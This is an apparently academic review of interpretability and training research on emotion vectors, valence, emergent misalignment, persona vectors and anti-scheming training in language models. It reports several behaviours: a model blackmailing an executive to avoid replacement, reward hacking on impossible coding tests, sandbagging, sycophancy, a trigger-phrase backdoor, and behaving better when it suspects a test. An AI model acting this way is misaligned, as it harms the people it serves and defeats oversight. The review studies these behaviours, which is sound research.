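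The researchers then added an emotion vector while the model was processing the description of an activity. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. But adding the "blissful" vector may work like rewriting the description to sound nicer, so the result doesn't show that the model was in a better mood when it chose.

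The blackmail test involved a more serious decision. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that a new AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The team used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognized the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. The rates below therefore show what the vectors can do, but provide little evidence of how the released model behaves.

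The table also includes a programming task that required the model to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed, so no honest solution could pass. All the lists in the tests happened to contain evenly spaced numbers, so a program could pass by using a short formula for their sum, but it would give wrong answers for other lists. Passing the tests this way defeats their purpose and is an example of reward hacking.

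| Steering | Blackmails Kyle | Cheats on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The steering in the table added a vector only 5% as long as a typical list of activations. The team also tried twice that strength on seven impossible programming tasks. At that strength, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered toward it. For "calm", the rate was about 65% when steered away and about 10% when steered toward it.

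Steering a model toward either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, while steering toward "desperate" made it more common. So not every disturbance makes a model behave worse, and the effect depends on which vector the researchers add. Valence alone doesn't explain the difference, because "sad" and "desperate" are both unpleasant.

### What changes along with the emotion

Blackmail became more common as the team increased anger to a strength of 2.5%, then less common beyond that. At 10%, the model sent news of the affair to the whole company, which left Kyle with no secret to keep and so no reason to give in. The researchers concluded from the transcripts that extreme anger had disrupted the model's planning. If the vectors belonged to an emotion part that supplied urges, and a separate reasoning part worked out how to satisfy them, steering toward anger should have changed what the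 model tried to do but left its planning intact.

Reducing nervousness also led to more blackmail, for a different reason. Without steering, the model usually expressed some moral concern even when it went on to blackmail Kyle. With less nervousness, it wrote confidently and expressed few reservations, and in one run it argued that the blackmail was ethically justified. An engineer who removed nervousness to help the model think clearly might also remove some of its moral caution. Winkielman, Inzlicht and Harmon-Jones described something similar in people, whose self-control often starts with a mildly unpleasant feeling. The finding about moral reservations comes from reading transcripts, so it is less precise than the blackmail rates.

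Kindness and honesty were also hard to separate, as steering with the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector alone did not make the model both warm and willing to disagree. In one test, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely disagreed and suggested ways to check. Steering toward "loving" made the model encourage the belief, while steering away from "loving" made it disagree more bluntly. Across many such conversations, steering toward any of the three emotions made the model more likely to flatter or give in to users, and steering away made it harsher.

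Steering with an emotion vector can change a model's decisions without making its text sound emotional. When the researchers steered away from "calm" on the list task, the model's output included capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Steering toward "desperate" led to just as much cheating, but the reasoning in the example they published was orderly and had no visible sign of emotion. Training a model to sound composed could therefore leave the desperation vector's influence on its choices in place.

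These results count against interventional separation between emotion and reason as wholes. It may still hold between some processes, since the "desperate" vector could change the decision to cheat without changing the tone. Each vector is a pattern across activations that also carry everything else the model has taken from the text, so it isn't a part in the ordinary sense. Sofroniew and colleagues also say similar methods would find vectors for many other concepts, such as hunger or soreness.

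### A mood that the network rebuilds at each word

The researchers found no activity in Sonnet 4.5 that persists the way a person's sadness does when they read a cheerful sentence after getting terrible news. The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. If the assistant writes a story about a frightened child, they track the child's fear for a while. The model has separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and for that of the other person in the conversation, but it uses the same two sets whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or a character in a story.

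The team looked for a lasting emotional state by training another probe on dialogues in which a character felt an emotion but hid it or talked about something else. The probe picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

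A lasting state could still exist in a form that these probes miss. Most current language models, including this one, are transformers, which use attention to retrieve information from their activations at earlier words. The model might therefore reconstruct the assistant's emotion from those activations whenever it becomes relevant. The assistant would then appear to have a steady mood, although there would be no continuously active mood for an engineer to remove.

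### Emotion circuits and an agent with three jobs

A vector shows that a pattern influences the output, but not which components produce the pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) traced emotional expression to particular neurons and attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier words), and changed the emotional content of a model's text by intervening on these circuits. This work came closer to identifying a mechanism than the Anthropic team's did. But a circuit that gives text an emotional tone need not be the one through which desperation leads to cheating, since Sonnet 4.5 could cheat without expressing emotion in its text.

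Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, measured how emotion affects reasoning. They steered Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). They found the steering directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the model the same task with different emotional labels, picked out the features that changed most, and steered with those features on a scale from −10 to 10, where 0 is neutral.

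The table gives the best setting they found for each dimension, where they report one, and the change relative to neutral.

| Measure | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on logic, code and math | 3.4% higher (positive) | 4.7% higher (at +3) | Up to 14.5% higher (varies by task) |
| Unsafe answers | 52.7% fewer (at −3) | 21.7% fewer (at −3) | 68.3% fewer (at +6) |
| Agent's overall success | 16.0% higher (at −3) | 16.7% higher (at +3) | 28.0% higher (at +3) |

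Performance usually peaked at a moderate setting on one side of neutral and fell toward the extremes, whereas neutral should have been best if emotion only got in the way of reasoning. However, the best of several settings will probably beat neutral by luck alone. Sun and colleagues checked for this with randomly chosen features. On a logic test, the gap between the best and worst results along the valence scale was 34.1% of the average with the emotion features and 3.4% with random ones. This is good evidence of a real effect on logic, but they did not run the check on the agent. Some of the safety gain from high dominance may also be worth little, because the model often gave a stock refusal.

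The agent had a planner, a decider that judged plans and chose among answers, and an executor that carried out the steps. Slightly negative valence (−3) produced 33.2% more workable plans than neutral, but the decider did best with slightly positive valence (+3), and steering affected the executor least. Emotion therefore affects different parts of deliberation differently. An engineer might be able to change how the agent plans without much effect on how it uses its tools, which is a case of interventional separation. But this separation is between planning and carrying out a plan, which both count as reasoning in the old division between emotion and reason.

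### Is a vector for fear anything like fear?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that these vectors amount to emotions, even in a purely functional sense that requires neither a body nor conscious feeling. In their view, emotions have two functions, which are to interpret a situation and to reorganize how a person processes what comes next. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to escape, and it lasts long enough to shape an episode of behavior.

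They grant that Sonnet 4.5 picks up the emotional significance of a situation but object that its vectors are too consistent. To them, a vector that represents fear every time looks more like a learned concept than an emotion, because Lindquist's team and others found no single brain signature for human fear.

However, the consistency comes partly from the method. Averaging 1,200 stories gives one fear vector no matter how much the stories differ, so the vector doesn't measure how much the model's responses to individual frightening situations vary. Similarly, the average pattern for anger in the earlier six-area example matched no single episode. Calling the vector a learned concept also doesn't rule out emotion on every theory, since according to the theory of constructed emotion, people's emotions depend on learned concepts too.

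Having the concept of an emotion is not enough to have the emotion. A novelist can write about despair all day while cheerful, and the concept has little effect on the novelist's own decisions. But the "desperate" vector changed whether the model blackmailed Kyle. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that the model acts by writing what the assistant would do next, so a concept of desperation that it applies to the assistant can influence its actions as an emotion would.

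Goldenberg and Gross consider the second function, reorganizing processing, more important. They point out that a language model performs the same fixed series of computations for each word, and they say that its emotion vectors affect the output as any other feature of the context does. They conclude that nothing in the model corresponds to narrowed attention or faster decisions.

This goes further than the evidence. A transformer performs a fixed series of computations, but its activations determine how much weight each earlier word gets, so a vector added at one layer can change how later layers weight those words. The steering experiments recorded what the model wrote and chose, so they can't show whether fear narrows its attention. Some of the effects do look like changes in processing. Strong anger disrupted planning, and the agent that Sun's team steered revised its plans 23.2% less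 often at a valence of +6 than at neutral. But a vector for an unemotional fact, such as a deadline, might have similar effects. Comparing the two would test the claim that emotion vectors work like any other context.

The objection is stronger on how long emotions last. In the steering experiments, the effect lasted because the researchers kept adding the vector. Without steering, there is some sign of an episode with a beginning and an end. In one programming task, the "desperate" vector rose as attempts failed and dropped after the model's shortcut passed the tests. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* cites a similar finding by Soligo and colleagues, in which Google's Gemma 3 acted increasingly frustrated as users kept rejecting its answers. In both cases, the model could have reread the failures at each step, so the pattern does not require a state that lasts from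 one word to the next.

On either side's account, the model has no separate emotion part. If Goldenberg and Gross are right, the vectors are knowledge about emotion, which the model uses in its reasoning along with its other knowledge. Otherwise, the vectors change the reasoning itself.

### Scoring what models like

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether models treat some experiences as good for them and others as bad. As the philosopher Williams describes it in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the researchers showed a model two conversations, presented as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They did this with 56 models, some of which also compared images or sounds.

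From the answers, they estimated a utility for each experience, which is a number for how much the model prefers it. Because a model may answer differently on different occasions, each utility has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. In the standard version of this method, the probability that the model prefers A to B is:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.7. The square root is 0.99, so x is about 1.01, and the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

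The models' answers were consistent enough for utility scores to predict them fairly well, especially in larger models. Positive personal reflection scored 2.30, programming 0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and users' attempts to get around the safety rules −1.63. Models that could end conversations were more likely to end low-scoring ones, though the strength of this tendency varied a lot between models. In 12 models with public weights, a probe of the internal activations predicted the choices 82.9% of the time, nearly as well as the utility scores did (84.6%).

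The scores also correlated with a simpler measure, the models' ratings of their own happiness from 1 to 7, with an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models. Both measures depend on asking the model about its happiness, so even a model that was only playing a role would probably show some agreement between them.

Ren's team also optimized text to win these comparisons. One result describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived tests, models preferred a text of this kind to saving a human life. It seems more likely that the optimization found words that win the comparison for some other reason than that the models rank a pleasant paragraph above a life. As with the animals that Hayden and Niv discussed, the values assigned to a model can fit its choices well without explaining them.

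### A maze of rulers and receipts

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, started from reward instead of words about happiness. They built a maze out of three emoji with no obvious emotional meaning: a card index, a set square and a receipt. They trained a small language model to navigate it by typing compass directions. Reaching the set square earned a reward, reaching the card index brought a penalty, and reaching the receipt brought a very small one. They called the set square Gold and the card index Mold, but the model never saw those names.

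After training, the researchers computed one vector for moves that led to Gold and another for moves that led to Mold. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions. Steering toward Mold made the model's answers more negative in tone and lowered its confidence in them. The model also refused more requests and fell into loops of self-doubt, repeatedly retracting steps of its own calculation. Steering toward Gold had the opposite effects on tone, confidence and refusals. On math and general knowledge questions, the Gold vector was more active when the model had answered correctly.

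The same vectors also worked when the researchers added them to a model that had never been trained on the maze. They concluded that the reward had used a scale the model already had, which they call a functional welfare axis. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* defines this axis in its abstract as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. The researchers got the same effects after switching which emoji earned the reward, so the effects did not come from what the emoji meant.

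This axis is hard to assign to either emotion or reason. It affects the pleasantness of the model's tone, which seems emotional, but also its confidence and its willingness to recheck a calculation, which are part of reasoning. It is also only loosely linked to emotion words. Williams reports a cosine similarity of 0.12 between the axis and the main pleasant–unpleasant direction among the emotion vectors, which means the two are nearly at right angles (about 83 degrees). In a discussion of the results, Han said he didn't think the trained model "likes" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, although his team had not studied this rigorously.

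### Liking, wanting, judging and acting

Williams argues that none of these studies has shown that a model has valence, even if we set consciousness aside. He agrees that they found internal states with some of the features of valence. The states have a positive and a negative side, vary in strength, and respond to situations in a fairly regular way without anyone asking the model how it feels. But other kinds of state have all of these features too.

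A system can have a preference, meaning a disposition to pursue something, without being in a pleasant state when it gets it. Researchers have found a similar difference in animals, where liking a reward and wanting it depend on different brain networks and can occur separately. A system can also judge value without much pleasure or distress, as a calm chess player does when following how well the game is going. Han's axis might be only a judgment of this kind, a running estimate of success.

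Valence should also motivate a creature to seek pleasant states and avoid unpleasant ones. Ren comes closest to testing this by giving models the option to end a conversation. But a model might end a conversation because it has learned that the request is inappropriate, and say that the conversation made it sad because a decent assistant would say so. Williams notes that nobody tested whether steering along the direction found by Ren's probe would by itself make a model end a conversation.

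He proposes a stricter test based on painkillers, which people take to change a feeling without changing its cause. A model would choose among three buttons. One would add to the suspected valence vector, one would subtract from it, and one would do nothing. The model would start without information about which button did what, and it would write nothing between choices, so it couldn't infer the effect from its own words. If the vector works like valence, the model should come to prefer the button that adds to it, especially when it starts from a negative state.

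Role-play is the hardest alternative to rule out. An actor keeps track of a character's pain to portray it, but isn't in pain. Sonnet 4.5 uses the same emotion vectors for the assistant, the user and characters in stories, as we would expect if it were portraying all of them. Williams suggests steering a model to play different characters, such as a philosopher and a real estate agent. If its apparent pleasure in abstract debate rises for the philosopher and falls for the agent, he would take that as evidence that the pleasure belongs to a role.

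That conclusion isn't certain, because people's pleasures also depend on their characters. Some philosophers hold that if there are any mental states here, they belong to the character and not to the network that produces it. Williams replies that a language model seems to represent its character explicitly in a small part of its activations, much as an actor keeps a role in mind, whereas a human personality emerges from the whole person. The distinction matters less for the blackmail test, because Kyle receives the same email either way, but it could affect which changes to the model would prevent the blackmail.

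*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more favorable to this research. It proposes three tests for attributing functional welfare to a model. Several measures should agree, and the state should predict behavior outside the setting that produced it. If developers have fine-tuned a model to change its welfare, it should also still differ from the original when both get the same conversation history. These are sensible checks that a result is robust, but a stable preference or a consistently played character could pass all of them, so passing them doesn't settle Williams's question. The tests may be enough for predicting what a model will do, which is the paper's main focus.

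The best evidence that a model has something like a value signal comes from Gilg and colleagues. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracked how much it preferred each of two tasks, and steering along that direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. This is stronger evidence than Ren's scores because steering changes the choice by altering the model's internal activity. However, the effect appeared in a version of Gemma 3 and not in a larger Qwen model. Removing the direction from Gemma also left its ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the model did not need it to make them.

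## Whether a network's values sit in a part that can be added or removed

Steering changes a model only while a researcher keeps adding the vector. Training changes the model's weights, which gives researchers another way to test whether its values are separate from its competence. They have trained models to have a bad programming habit and to be friendlier. If values and competence are separate, the first kind of training should not affect what a model says about politics, and the second should not make it worse at answering medical questions.

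### A lesson in bad code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when people asked it about unrelated topics. Researchers call such answers misaligned, meaning that they conflict with what the developers intended.

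The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected and 6% on 48 that the team had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. Betley's team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. This version gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so someone testing it without the phrase would have found little wrong.

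The controls are the most informative part of the experiment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that a model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code after the team had rewritten the requests to say that the user needed it for a security class. The insecure code was nearly identical with and without this explanation, so the difference in the models' behavior must have come from what the code implied about its author. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program probably can't be trusted about other things, whereas writing one on request for a class is no reason for distrust.

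This contrast may not hold for every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and found misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the classroom version. The first training step on the insecure code pushed the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers than the first step on the classroom version, but this difference no longer showed in the model's behavior by the end of training.

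The effect itself is much easier to reproduce. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. They also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. It became misaligned too, even though it received only a score and had no malicious text to copy. Some of these models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" persona.

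One of the team's experiments tested whether insecure code had made models misaligned by removing their safety training, which developers usually add late in development. The team used bad advice to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Beforehand, this version gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas but was not broadly malicious. Afterward, it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version became, so the loss of safety training can't explain its misalignment.

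### How one direction can change so many answers

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. To find each direction, they prompted the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. When they later fine-tuned models on flawed data, the activations shifted along these directions, and the size of the shift correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much of the trait the models then showed.

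Without choosing a list of traits in advance, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. Steering with each one identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar work on four models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned, and the web pages that best matched the important features included many stories about villains.

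It may seem odd that something so small can affect answers on every subject. An invented example shows how. Suppose one number inside the network, p, represents how malicious the speaker is, and the chance of a harmful answer is:

P(harmful answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + 2p))

Here b is a separate number for each topic. Fine-tuning on bad code raises p from 0 to 3 and changes nothing else.

| Topic | b | Harmful answers when p = 0 | Harmful answers when p = 3 |
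|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −5 | 0.7% | 73% |
| Medicine | −6 | 0.2% | 50% |
| Politics | −7 | 0.1% | 27% |

The training examples were all about code, but answers about medicine and politics changed too because they also depend on p. One number represents the trait, yet it affects many answers.

Training could have produced the same bad code by raising b for code from −5 to 1, without affecting the other topics. Researchers still disagree about why it tends to change something like p instead. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Soligo and colleagues showed that the broad change is easier for the model to learn. Another group attributes the change to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. The features therefore overlap, and strengthening one also strengthens its neighbors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers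 have supported the rival explanations with different models and data, which makes the explanations hard to compare.

A single number is also too simple a measure of a model's values, because "bad values" seems to cover several dispositions that often occur together. Models trained on insecure code are more inclined to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less factual, whereas steering it with one of the sarcasm features did make it less factual.

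The example also explains a strange remedy. Chen's team added the vector for evil to a model while fine-tuning it on flawed data, then removed the vector, and the model ended up less evil than it would have been otherwise. If the researchers supply p = 3 themselves, training doesn't have to raise p. Steering the opposite way can make a model worse. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from the bad persona during training raised misaligned answers from 24% to 51%, possibly because the training compensated.

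### Taking the bad character out again

If p were an ordinary part, an engineer could remove it and keep everything else. Nadaf tried hard to do something like this. Nadaf first had an unmodified model process the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a few directions, in a space of 5,120 dimensions, that were similar for four unrelated subjects.

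Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, and nearly all its responses were still coherent.

But the model with the blocked directions also failed to learn the narrow task it was being trained on, which was giving bad advice. Its score on that task fell from 0.90 to 0. This result partly follows from how the task was scored, because the score used the same scale of good and bad answers as the measure of misalignment. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice on one subject may already be part of the broader disposition, in which case nobody could teach a model to do it without also teaching some of that disposition.

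Removing the directions after training worked less well. Blocking them in the finished model's activations eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit them out of the weights failed. All of these results come from one researcher's work on one model, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

Further training corrects misalignment better than editing the network directly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned insecure code and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of good health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. After longer retraining, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Its general misalignment was nearly gone, but more of its habit of writing insecure code remained. The retraining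 had therefore separated a general disposition from a specific habit that the model had learned from the same examples.

A network can also regain one good value without fully regaining others. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two methods of steering toward honesty raised that score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's. Yet the steered model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% and 20.8% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning.

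### Warmer and less accurate

Training a model to be friendly is a fairer test than training it on malicious examples, which would be expected to have bad side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with checkable answers.

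The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken opinions to the questions.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors in the warm models (percentage points) |
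|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth caused the errors. The warm models gave shorter replies, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. They also fine-tuned "cold" versions of three of the models on the same conversations in a direct, neutral style. These versions did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself hadn't caused the errors.

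The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models probably still had much of the knowledge they failed to use in conversation, like the vmPFC patients who knew which decks were bad but chose from them anyway. A person asking about her medicine would still be worse off with a warm model, so similar test scores don't show that warmth and competence are separate.

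The most likely cause is the text that models learn from, in which kind people tell white lies and avoid contradicting their friends. If so, training on different examples could weaken the link between warmth and inaccuracy. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to trick into harmful answers. They rewrote the training conversations so that disagreeable users received warm but calming replies, and this made the models less vulnerable. Ibrahim's team had found no change in how often warm models refused openly harmful requests, so the weakness may appear only when someone tries to get around the refusal. Neither study shows that warmth has to reduce accuracy, though it does by default, and skilled nurses are both warm and accurate.

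### Networks that do have parts

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, show that at least some functions of a language model can be traced to particular parts of it. They gave six ordinary models 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic), social reasoning or physical reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. They then replaced those neurons' activity with activity from a slightly altered problem that had a different answer.

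Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind, but by only 2.5 points on tasks of a different kind. This separation comes close to what Simon meant by near-decomposability, though no engineer designed it. It was weaker for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 and 2.0 points respectively.

The team didn't test any tasks involving values. The closest was social reasoning, which included predicting that someone will be angry if a colleague takes credit for her work. Having that ability doesn't imply having good values, since a swindler needs it as much as a friend does. The same experiment would be worth running on moral judgment, since the method can evidently find separate parts where they exist.

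Other researchers have built the parts in deliberately. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, copied each layer of a small language model four times to make four "experts", for language, logic, social understanding and knowledge of the world. A small network called a router sends each word or piece of a word to one expert. The team first trained the experts on 3,055 examples in which another model had labeled each sentence with the expert that should handle it. They then trained the router, and finally trained the whole system on about 939,000 ordinary instructions and responses. The experts kept their specialties through this last stage, although nothing in the training required it.

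Removing the logic expert made the model much worse at mathematics, while removing the social expert made it slightly better. One version solved 34.7% of a set of school math problems with all four experts and 39.0% without the one the researchers judged least relevant. The 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* reports the same pattern in a model about three times the size. But the separation is limited, since the model did little better than guessing on any task without the language expert, and removing the world expert also hurt some social tasks.

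An engineer could use this recipe to build a fifth expert labeled "conscience", and it would be easy to remove. But the other experts would still have learned from hundreds of thousands of responses that people chose as good answers, and those responses reflect judgments about what is helpful, polite or dangerous. The remaining planner would therefore still have values.

Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, built a much smaller network with one pathway for intuition and another for deliberation. It predicts how people answer 64 syllogisms, such as "All artists are bakers; some bakers are chemists; what follows?" Both pathways receive the same syllogism, but neither receives anything from the other. Deleting the intuition pathway would not change any of the deliberation pathway's answers, so the two are about as mechanistically separate as parts of a network can be.

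On syllogisms that the network had not seen in training, the intuition pathway's predictions correlated at 0.73 with people's answers, compared with 0.82 for the deliberation pathway. The deliberation pathway combines five internal states. Deleting the most important one reduced the pathway's correlation on a test set from 0.85 to 0.26, while deleting another had no effect.

The pathways do less than their labels suggest, though. Anthony trained both to predict the same answers, but gave the intuition pathway only four hidden units and the deliberation pathway 24. The intuition pathway is therefore a smaller network doing the same task, with no feeling involved. The deliberation pathway scored higher than an undivided network (0.71), but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthony acknowledges that this pathway does not deliberate in the human sense, since it never searches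 for a counterexample or revises a conclusion.

### Training a model to reason about principles

A developer can also try to put the values into the reasoning itself instead of adding a separate checker for its results. OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. The model first receives a request along with written rules and reasons about how the rules apply before it answers. A second model, also given the rules, grades the results. The developers then fine-tune the model on the best examples with the rules deleted from the prompt, so it has to learn to recall them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow the rules.

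In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried using the method to reduce covert behavior (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). A model acts covertly if it deliberately hides or distorts information that matters to its task. For example, it may fail a test on purpose after reading that a high score would keep it from being released. The researchers trained two reasoning models on a short set of principles against such behavior, then tested them in 26 kinds of situations that differed from those in training.

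| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, and it carried over to new situations, though some serious cases remained. The result is hard to interpret mainly because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this suspicion, and more common when they weakened it.

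An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model acts covertly 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 35% of cases, its overall rate is 0.2 × 0.65, or 13%. If training makes it suspect a test in 98% of cases and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%. This is an extreme case, chosen to match the o3 figures, and the real training probably did more than make the model suspicious. But the researchers could not rule out that suspicion accounts for part of the improvement, and the before-and-after rates alone aren't enough to show how large a part.

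### Does a steerable model have a character?

Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence is relevant to a model that behaves well because it detects signs of being watched. A virtuous person wants to do the right thing, while a merely continent person does it against her inclinations, though both may return a lost wallet. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) uses this distinction to argue that language models have emotions in a limited functional sense but no character. Emotion vectors can change what a model does, but character requires what Aristotle called a *hexis*, a stable disposition to feel and act in certain ways.

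Zare argues that an artificial system would need three things to have one. Something must be at stake for it, as when a robot's battery runs low and it has to change its plans. Its past must change how it responds later, which takes more than looking up a record of old conversations. It also needs a lasting model of itself that ties this history to its values. Zare thinks current language models lack all three, and takes the work on persona vectors as a sign that a model's persona is "a controllable parameter rather than a self-maintaining commitment".

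Zare also proposes a test in which researchers would push a model's internal state away from its usual one, hold it there for a while and then stop intervening. A model with a stable disposition should return to behaving appropriately, even in new situations that contain no reminder of how to behave. The researchers would compare it with a second model that had behaved equally well before the test, but only because a prompt told it to.

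The evidence from steering is weaker than Zare suggests, because drugs and brain damage can change people's moral judgments too, and we don't conclude from this that healthy people have no character. How easily a disposition changes seems more relevant than whether it can change. That favors Zare, since 120 examples of good code were enough to reverse GPT-4o's malice, and few people reform that quickly. But while the malice lasted, it appeared unprompted across unrelated subjects, which is much of what we usually mean by a disposition.

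The requirement that a system have something at stake is also open to question. Zare considers the objection that text could play the same role for a system as its battery, and replies that a model can ignore a sentence about an empty battery but not the empty battery itself. This explains how a system could have something to lose, but not why honesty or concern for other people should depend on it. Zare concedes that the paper argues for the three conditions but doesn't show that they are necessary.

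People with severe amnesia raise a similar doubt, because they can remain recognizably kind or irritable even though they can't remember new events in their lives. Zare could answer that their characters formed earlier, while their memories still worked. But a language model's dispositions also formed earlier, during training, and Zare would have to explain why that history doesn't count when theirs does.

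Even a system that met all three conditions might not be good. Zare accepts that a cruel disposition can be as stable as a kind one, and that recovering from a disturbance doesn't show whether the state a system returns to is worth having. A developer who isn't sure a model's values are right therefore has a reason to keep them easy to change.

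## Ethics modules that check what an agent does

A developer can keep an agent's values easy to change by storing them outside the part of the system that acts. One component proposes an action, and an ethics module checks it before the agent carries it out. Engineers have tried this design with armed drones, small humanoid robots, programs that play text adventures and, most recently, agents built on language models.

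An engineer can disconnect such a module, but the agent may still have values without it, as with the imagined "conscience" expert. The module may also be useless without extensive support from the rest of the system. To find out how much support it needs, we have to look at what each module receives, computes and sends on.

### A governor for armed robots

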